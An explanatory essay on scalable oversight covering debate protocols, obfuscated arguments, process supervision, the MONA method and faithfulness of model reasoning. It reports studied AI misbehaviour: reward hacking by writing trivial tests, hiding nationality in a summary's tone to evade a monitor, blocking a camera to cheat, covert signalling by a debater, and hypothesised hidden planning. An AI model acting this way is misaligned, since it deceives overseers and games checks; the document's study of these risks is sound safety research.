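If both debaters play perfectly, debate can provably settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs only a moderate amount of time. But real debaters have to learn to debate, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of any study of scalable oversight.

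In 2018, Irving and colleagues could test only a toy version of debate. The judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the correct side won 88.9% of the time.

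Later experiments used people or language models as judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), these judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive findings come from tests where the judge could not see the reference material. Debaters can help such a judge by quoting the missing facts, but it is harder to help a judge who has all the facts and cannot follow the reasoning.

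### Flaws that neither debater can find

The PSPACE proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the false count. A real opponent may be sure that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how this problem came up when a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. Debaters with wrong answers found several ways to win, and the team found rules to stop some of them. For example, a debater could make only true subclaims that together gave a false impression. The team therefore added a question to each round about which answer the subclaims favoured, so that the opponent could contest how the subclaims were combined as well as the subclaims themselves.

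*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a problem that no rule fixed, which they call obfuscated arguments. Such an argument is wrong because a few of its many steps are false, and neither debater knows which ones. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number *X* and say that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could see that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes.

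More generally, a debater can defend a false conclusion by picking a related claim that has an even chance of being true, then asserting both the claim and that it implies the conclusion. In formal logic, exactly one of these two assertions is false. The debater can defend each of them in the same way with a new claim, which gives four steps, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds. Exactly one step is still false, and finding it requires settling claims that the debater chose because they were uncertain.

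Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. A judge who checks five at random will find the false step 5% of the time. If the judge began by thinking a flaw was 50% likely, five clean checks would lower that only to about 49%. Random checks work much better if an argument can fail only when many steps are false. With ten false steps out of 100, five checks find at least one of them 42% of the time.

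Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. For one question, they had about 30 steps with less than half written out. At the final steps, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the correct side. The group was small and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, but its experience showed that people could create the problem in ordinary language, without cryptography.

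Part of the difficulty is that the steps a person can judge may not match the debater's own way of thinking. Long experience can justify an expert's confidence but be hard to turn into an argument for a layperson. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI model may reach its answer by a short route, while the argument a person could judge is too long for the model to write out. The model's skill at the original problem may not help it find an error in the long argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can probably establish only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

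*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument. For a large change to a program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece works, which would lose much of debate's efficiency.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains after the opening step.

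1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
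4. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and works out which answer it implies. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a person judges the subclaim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

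Suppose the prover hides one false step among 100 by splitting a false conclusion into ten subclaims and each subclaim into ten steps. The estimator gives the conclusion no chance of being true but cannot locate the flaw. It can assume that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. After the next split, each step has a 99% chance. If the prover bets that the step it ends on has a more than 99% chance of being true, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The prover can do no better than pick a step at random, so on average it breaks even.

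The estimator needs a joint distribution over the ten subclaims. If it treated them as independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, even though the conclusion is known to be false. But joint distributions quickly become too large to handle. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and 100 have about 10³⁰, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

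The protocol also has to protect correct arguments from an estimator that casts a little doubt on every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable decomposition. If the chance that a subclaim's answer changes is at most ε for every subclaim, then

$$P(\text{main answer changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where ρ is a number that should be small. The limit has to hold even if the subclaims tend to change together. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies do. To remove the majority, 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong. If those 50 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a one in four chance of being among them, so ρ is 4.

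By the main theorem, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable decomposition earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of levels, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, some estimator with not much more computing power limits the prover's average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn only about 80% of the honest prover's guaranteed average. This limit holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol gives the prover no incentive to make wrong arguments, although it rejects some correct ones.

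The guarantee assumes that the person judges the last step correctly, and it holds only on average over many questions. Training must also let the estimator adapt to the prover before the prover changes again. The proof constructs a suitable estimator using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one some other way. The theory is also new. Li, Xun and Chen found an error in the original theorem, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

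### Arguments that depend on every step

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol that works for the same kinds of problem. The opponent first checks how easily a few errors could overturn the conclusion. If this measure, ρ, is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the combining rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The opponent needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but it doesn't need to know which one is false.

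| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ | Chance of drawing a false subclaim if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers support it, and a majority is enough | 4 | At least 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
| All 100 steps must be true | 100 | At least 1 in 100 |

Suppose a debate has three levels, each with 99 papers and a ρ of 4. One run has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 final claims. The guarantee on catching false answers holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

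Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be true, their formula implies that a checker needs at least 90 checks to be right 95% of the time. Obfuscation is therefore a problem for any protocol of this kind, not just for debate under its early rules.

An overseer can respond by asking for a different kind of argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programming agent should supply enough tests that its case still holds if any one of them is weak. In the pipeline repair, the agent could compare the totals with the finance department's figures for many days, including busy sale days, instead of presenting a chain of reasoning that a single bad assumption would break. They also suggest having a computer check proofs of mathematical claims, since these proofs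 usually depend on every step.

Even a debater with the correct answer can choose its subclaims for other reasons. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in a mathematical model that a debater can slant its reported probabilities, too slightly to lose the debate, to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose looking for a persistent slant across several rounds, though this gives the verifier more work.

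### Judging and combining uncertain evidence

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the debaters agree on a simple combining rule, such as a majority vote, before they start. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that some of the most important work in AI safety lacks such a rule. Their example is an overall estimate of how likely a new AI agent is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

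Some of the subtasks would still need difficult judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new agent. Current protocols assume that one person can answer each subtask correctly, but experts may disagree about this one, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting the question further may only produce more questions of the same kind.

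Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing protocols cannot properly combine results that are both uncertain and correlated. In their example of ten papers that rest on one assumption, the assumption is a theory of how AI models behave. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1 against scheming, or a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose the reviewer still gives the shared theory a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The risk is then

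$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10$$

or about 10%, a hundred times higher, even if nobody made a mistake within any of the papers. Another ten papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

A reviewer can correct for a shared assumption once someone has noticed it, but Bowkis and colleagues expect many such assumptions to go unnoticed. AI agents with the same training may share errors, and so may their human reviewers. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but it would require trusting the agent to choose them.

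Irving and colleagues had a similar worry in 2018. They wrote that debate works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but might not work in general. Prover-estimator debate partly answers this, because a joint distribution can represent that ten papers are likely to fail together. But the method can handle only a few subclaims at a time, and it needs a known combining rule and a person who can settle the last step. A safety assessment may meet none of these conditions.

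Bowkis and colleagues' condition for division to help is that people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. Even when this condition holds, the benefit depends on the number of parts and how they combine. Suppose a reviewer judges a whole assessment correctly 60% of the time and each of its five parts correctly 90% of the time. If the conclusion needs all five parts, the reviewer will judge all of them correctly only 59% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but 90% of the time if the mistakes always occur together. Correlation makes this review more reliable, but it made the evidence weaker in the example of the ten papers. An overseer therefore cannot correct for correlation just by being more cautious about every result.

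## Approving each step instead of rewarding the result: process supervision and MONA

Under outcome supervision, an agent's trainer scores only the final result, such as whether the repaired pipeline gives the right total. In process supervision, the trainer scores each step along the way. This requires deciding where one step ends and the next begins, which builds subtask boundaries into the reward.

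### Mathematics problems

Early comparisons used mathematics, where a step is a line of working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on about 7,100 school word problems. In the process-supervised version, the model learned to imitate full human-written solutions. In the outcome-supervised version, it started from five worked examples, wrote its own solutions, and learned from those that reached the right answer.

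The model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers picked one either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second model trained to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. People checked the solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps.

| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
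|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but with outcome supervision, more of the correct answers had mistakes in their working. One solution correctly concludes that someone needs 12 face masks for two days, but includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for wrong steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

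The reward model was trained only on final answers, but it matched human judgements of individual steps more often (85%) than it matched its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where bad working rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result. For example, an assistant might raise its ratings by manipulating its users.

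In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder, competition-style problems and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose among many solutions from the same language model. The process-supervised reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train the language model against either reward model, so their result shows that step labels help to select good solutions but leaves open what a model would learn if it were rewarded for steps that the process-supervised model rated highly.

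Developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since relied mainly on outcome supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a leading example, in which fixed rules check whether the final answer is correct and in the right format. Its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether these scored outcomes or steps, because they had found such models open to reward hacking in large-scale training. They had tried scoring steps early in the project, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists their other reasons for giving up: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A page of exploratory reasoning may not divide into obvious units the way a calculation does.

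*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome supervision does not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that on long jobs it also gives every step the same credit, useful or not. Some developers have therefore gone back to scoring steps. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), programs that can already solve a game check each of the agent's moves. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model whose trainers keep a single final reward but reduce the credit for any message with a clear fault, such as an invalid or repeated command, even if the job succeeds.

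### The MONA objective

An agent can still learn to take steps that raise its later scores, even when every step is scored. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step also counts towards the steps before it. If the pipeline agent makes a test easy and its fix then scores highly as a result, training reinforces making the test easy.

An assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues described how to avoid this by rewarding each action only with the users' evaluation of that action. The assistant then gains nothing from any later change in their preferences.

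Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimises only the reward for the current step, which makes it myopic, but the overseer's approval is non-myopic because that reward includes a forecast of how much the step will help later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *sᵢ* that maximises

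$$r(s_i,a) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where the sum covers the rewards for all later steps up to the last one, *T*. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The sum over later steps has disappeared, and the forecast takes its place. It does the same job as the pseudo-rewards in the two-room maze, which told a short-sighted robot which exit was better for the rest of the trip.

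An agent trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, because an overseer can approve an early step for its later benefits. But training reinforces the step only as far as the overseer could foresee those benefits. Farquhar and colleagues proved that such an agent has an incentive to influence its current state and reward, but not later states or rewards. The current reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

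The trainer decides which rewards count towards which step, so the boundary between steps applies however the agent organises its own work, which isn't true of the headings in a report.

### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps earns a high total reward. They built three environments with a known multi-step hack. In each, they gave both training methods the same step-by-step rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

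In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of these tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower score in training but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who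 should write incorrect solutions, so the experiment does not show how MONA would affect a model that was trying its best from the start.

The second environment was a loan review. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, the best average score without using nationality was

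$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

After ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but stressed how little an English teacher with the same figures had left over. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and kept everything else the same, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

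The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead.

The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. In a version with a neural network, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

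MONA lowered the measured reward in all three environments, but mostly by removing reward that the designers did not want the agent to earn. The environments favoured the method because each had a built-in hack that earned more reward than doing the task as intended. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much MONA would reduce useful performance on a task where the final reward is mostly sound.

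### The length of a step

The pipeline repair can show which hacks MONA prevents. Suppose the agent writes a test in step 1 and a fix in step 2. The test can cover many days or one quiet day. An overseer scores the test, and the fix's score is the share of the test's checks it passes. The crude fix, which deletes genuine orders on busy days, passes the quiet-day test but would fail much of the many-day test. The scores below are invented.

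| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-day test, honest but imperfect fix | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Quiet-day test, crude fix | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Many-day test, fix that copies the expected totals | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Of the first two plans, ordinary training favours the quiet-day test, because its total reward is 1.8 rather than 1.6. This is a two-step hack, since the weak test and the crude fix raise the total reward only when combined. Under MONA, the agent compares 0.9 with 0.8 at step 1 and writes the broader test. The 1.0 it could have earned later does not affect that choice. The overseer does not have to suspect a hack, or even know that the crude fix exists, as long as it scores the better test higher.

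The third plan contains a one-step hack. At step 2, the agent can write a program that recognises the tested dates and prints the finance department's figures for them. This scores 1.0, against 0.7 for an honest fix, so MONA favours it too. Farquhar and colleagues note that their coding agent could have cheated similarly by checking for each expected test and returning a stored answer. Someone has to examine the step itself, spot the hack and score it lower, perhaps using debate or another form of scalable oversight.

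If the trainer treats the test and the fix as one step and rewards their total, the quiet-day plan again beats the honest one by 1.8 to 1.6, even under MONA. The agent has the same options as before, but the two-step hack now counts as one step.

The length of a step is therefore a safety choice. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than an agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one step. A trainer can also keep the steps short but lengthen the training horizon, so that rewards from a few steps count. In the grid, a longer horizon generally made the agent better at the task, until it was long enough for the agent to discover the camera trick. When the researchers made blocking the camera require more boxes, they could allow a longer horizon before the trick appeared. A trainer outside the laboratory won't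 know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and would have to guess low.

Short steps do not guarantee safety either. If the overseer gave the quiet-day test 0.95 because it was short and easy to read, MONA would teach the agent to write that test. The agent could then learn at step 2 that the crude fix passes it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn the first half of a hack by accident this way, but consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole hack.

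### Where the approval comes from

MONA requires the overseer to approve a step because it looks like a good idea, without using what the step led to, even though seeing outcomes is an obvious way to improve the overseer's forecasts. This rules out several automatic methods that derive step scores from final results. The reason for the requirement can be seen in the loan review, where Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy's decision earned the reward. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

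Real overseers will also make mistakes. When random errors were added to the forecasts in the grid, the one-step agent became less reliable, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact forecasts with small models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or the hack. The first two columns below come from data released with the original study.

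| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact forecasts | MONA, best learned forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or rediscover the hack.

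### Plans that the overseer cannot appreciate

The main objection to MONA is that it limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played what became known as Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would probably have rated this one poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

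The MONA paper argues that an overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to invent it. The agent could explain its idea first, though this would also give it more opportunity to persuade the overseer of a bad one. The overseer could spend far longer forecasting a step's consequences than the agent spends on the step, and could even commission a research project. The paper also proves that the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, although ordinary training will usually earn more of the measured reward.

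Farquhar and colleagues also argue that Go is unusual because its rules define winning exactly. When a reward may be faulty, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be a brilliant discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. They would give up some discoveries to avoid the exploits, but only for systems much more capable than those of January 2025. For agents of that time, they recommended better monitoring.

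Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expects this kind of supervision to greatly limit what advanced AI can do. He compares it to an employee who writes every email believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that a boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. Such an employee would have no reason to care whether the project succeeded. Byrnes also argues that some good steps make sense only to someone who knows everything the project has learned so far. To judge such a step fairly, an auditor might have to redo much of the project, in which case the human-drawn boundary would save the overseer little work.

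Byrnes accepts that the method stops training from gradually reinforcing attempts to gain power in the real world. He worries more about what happens within a step, where an agent might plan privately for five hours and then propose a single email, and the overseer would score only the email. To predict that score, the agent has to think about the future, because the overseer does. Byrnes thinks that in doing so it could come to have preferences about later events, and could one day propose an email that looks helpful but begins the agent's own plan. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that an agent will never attempt one. Shorter steps would leave less room for private planning, but Byrnes doubts that an agent limited to a little planning at a time could do much useful work.

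## Reported steps and actual steps: a language model doing addition

Process supervision scores the steps that a trainer can see. When the agent is a language model, many of those steps are the model's written account of its own work, which may not match the computation that produced the result. The degree to which they match, called faithfulness, is hard to measure because researchers can rarely observe the computation. Simple addition is one of the few tasks where they have observed enough of it to compare it with the model's account.

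### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

The model had worked out the sum differently, using two paths. One estimated its size, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit. The model had memorised, as many people do, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate was enough to settle on 95 instead of 85 or 105.

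In the school method, you need the carry from the ones before you can work out the tens digit. The model ran the two paths in parallel and used the estimate in place of the carry. Each line of its explanation is correct arithmetic, so a teacher marking it would find no mistake, but the model didn't reach 95 by those steps.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying the one. But it had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance, and it developed a different method during training.

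### Tracing and testing the paths

The researchers could not read these paths directly from the model's neurons, because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. So they trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million "features", of which only a few hundred are usually active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they traced how strongly the active features affected one another, removed weak connections, and manually grouped features with similar roles. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about how the original model reached its answer.

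Addition suits this method unusually well because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Even so, they mislabelled some features at first. For example, they mistook a feature that responds to adding 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the features for a final digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit. When the researchers suppressed the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But 39 + 59 is also 98, so that answer is consistent with carrying. The mostly intact estimate is better evidence against carrying, because in the school method the tens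 depend on the ones column. Suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, which fits less well because the same reasoning predicts 92.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in text with no plus sign. In a list of references, the model predicted 1995 as the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

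The method leaves much unexplained. The second network copies the first imperfectly, so the diagrams contain error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another. A diagram can therefore show that the model combined a 6 and a 9 without showing how it selected them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic estimated that each diagram took a few hours to understand, even for prompts of a few dozen words. The method can prove that a report can be wrong, but it is far too slow for checking an agent's reports every day.

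In some cases the model's internal steps resembled a person's. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. But the model also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the human decomposition described only part of the computation.

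### Correct answers that the correct steps lose

If a model can take such shortcuts, leading it through the proper steps might make it fail. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,433 factual questions from six collections, with no way to look anything up. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its subquestions were which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. A language model wrote the decompositions, partly from steps supplied with the questions, and people checked every one. A model that answered all the subquestions correctly would therefore also get the final answer right.

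Each model answered every question in three ways: directly, by answering a full list of subquestions together, and by answering the subquestions one at a time in separate calls that did not include the original question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on three of the collections.

| Model | Questions | Direct | Full list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
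| Llama 3.3 70B | Bamboogle | 45.5 | 72.4 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | FRAMES | 26.6 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MuSiQue | 24.5 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Bamboogle | 84.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | FRAMES | 72.3 | 72.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | MuSiQue | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

The decomposition helped the weaker model a great deal but helped GPT-5.1 only a little. Answering one subquestion at a time lowered GPT-5.1's score by more than six points on two of these collections.

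In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. It correctly gave 5 August 1948 when it answered directly, but when it worked through the subquestions, it named the wrong artist and gave that person's date of birth. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that such correct answers come from shortcuts, like the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. They did not look inside the models, though, and Gemini may have recalled the right artist under one wording and the wrong one under another.

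Disagreement between the two routes was a useful warning of error. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its decomposed answer with the full list, both were wrong in 67.1% of cases, only the direct answer was right in 17.6%, and only the decomposed answer was right in 15.3%. The direct answer was therefore wrong in 82.4% of disagreements, but switching to the decomposed answer would have slightly reduced accuracy. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost the same.

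On the Bamboogle questions, disagreement between the direct and decomposed answers flagged 63% of GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers, while asking the model whether it was sure flagged 37%. On the CRAG questions, disagreement flagged only 40%, because the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Detecting these errors may not require decomposition. Madhwal and colleagues also asked some models the same direct question seven times and flagged answers without near-unanimous support. On a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, this did better than comparing direct and decomposed answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.67 against 0.61), but worse for three weaker models.

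An overseer could use a human's decomposition without forcing the agent to follow it. The agent would solve the task by its own method, a separate run would follow the human's steps, and a person would review the cases where the results differ.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

An earlier study, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), tried to make the stated steps more faithful. It tested three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model related to Claude 1.3. In the first, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step and then answered. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in the same text. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate context that left out the original question, then used the results to choose a final answer.

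The researchers tested whether the model relied on its stated steps by inserting a mistake into one of them and letting the model continue from there. If the final answer never changed, the model probably wasn't relying on the steps. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its written reasoning, so any loss of accuracy pointed to an influence missing from that reasoning.

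| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The subquestion format alone made answers depend more on the written steps, but it also made the model more open to the user's suggestion. Answering each subquestion in a separate context reduced the suggestion's influence by more than half compared with ordinary reasoning, because the model didn't see the suggestion while answering. The suggestion could still affect the last step, when the model saw the whole question again. Using separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about four points.

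These tests are indirect. A changed answer shows that the text affected the result, but the text may still be an incomplete account of how the model reached it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the model's actual reasoning.

### What training does to visible reasoning

Overseers can search a reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this form of oversight promising but imperfect, and warn that developers' decisions could destroy it.

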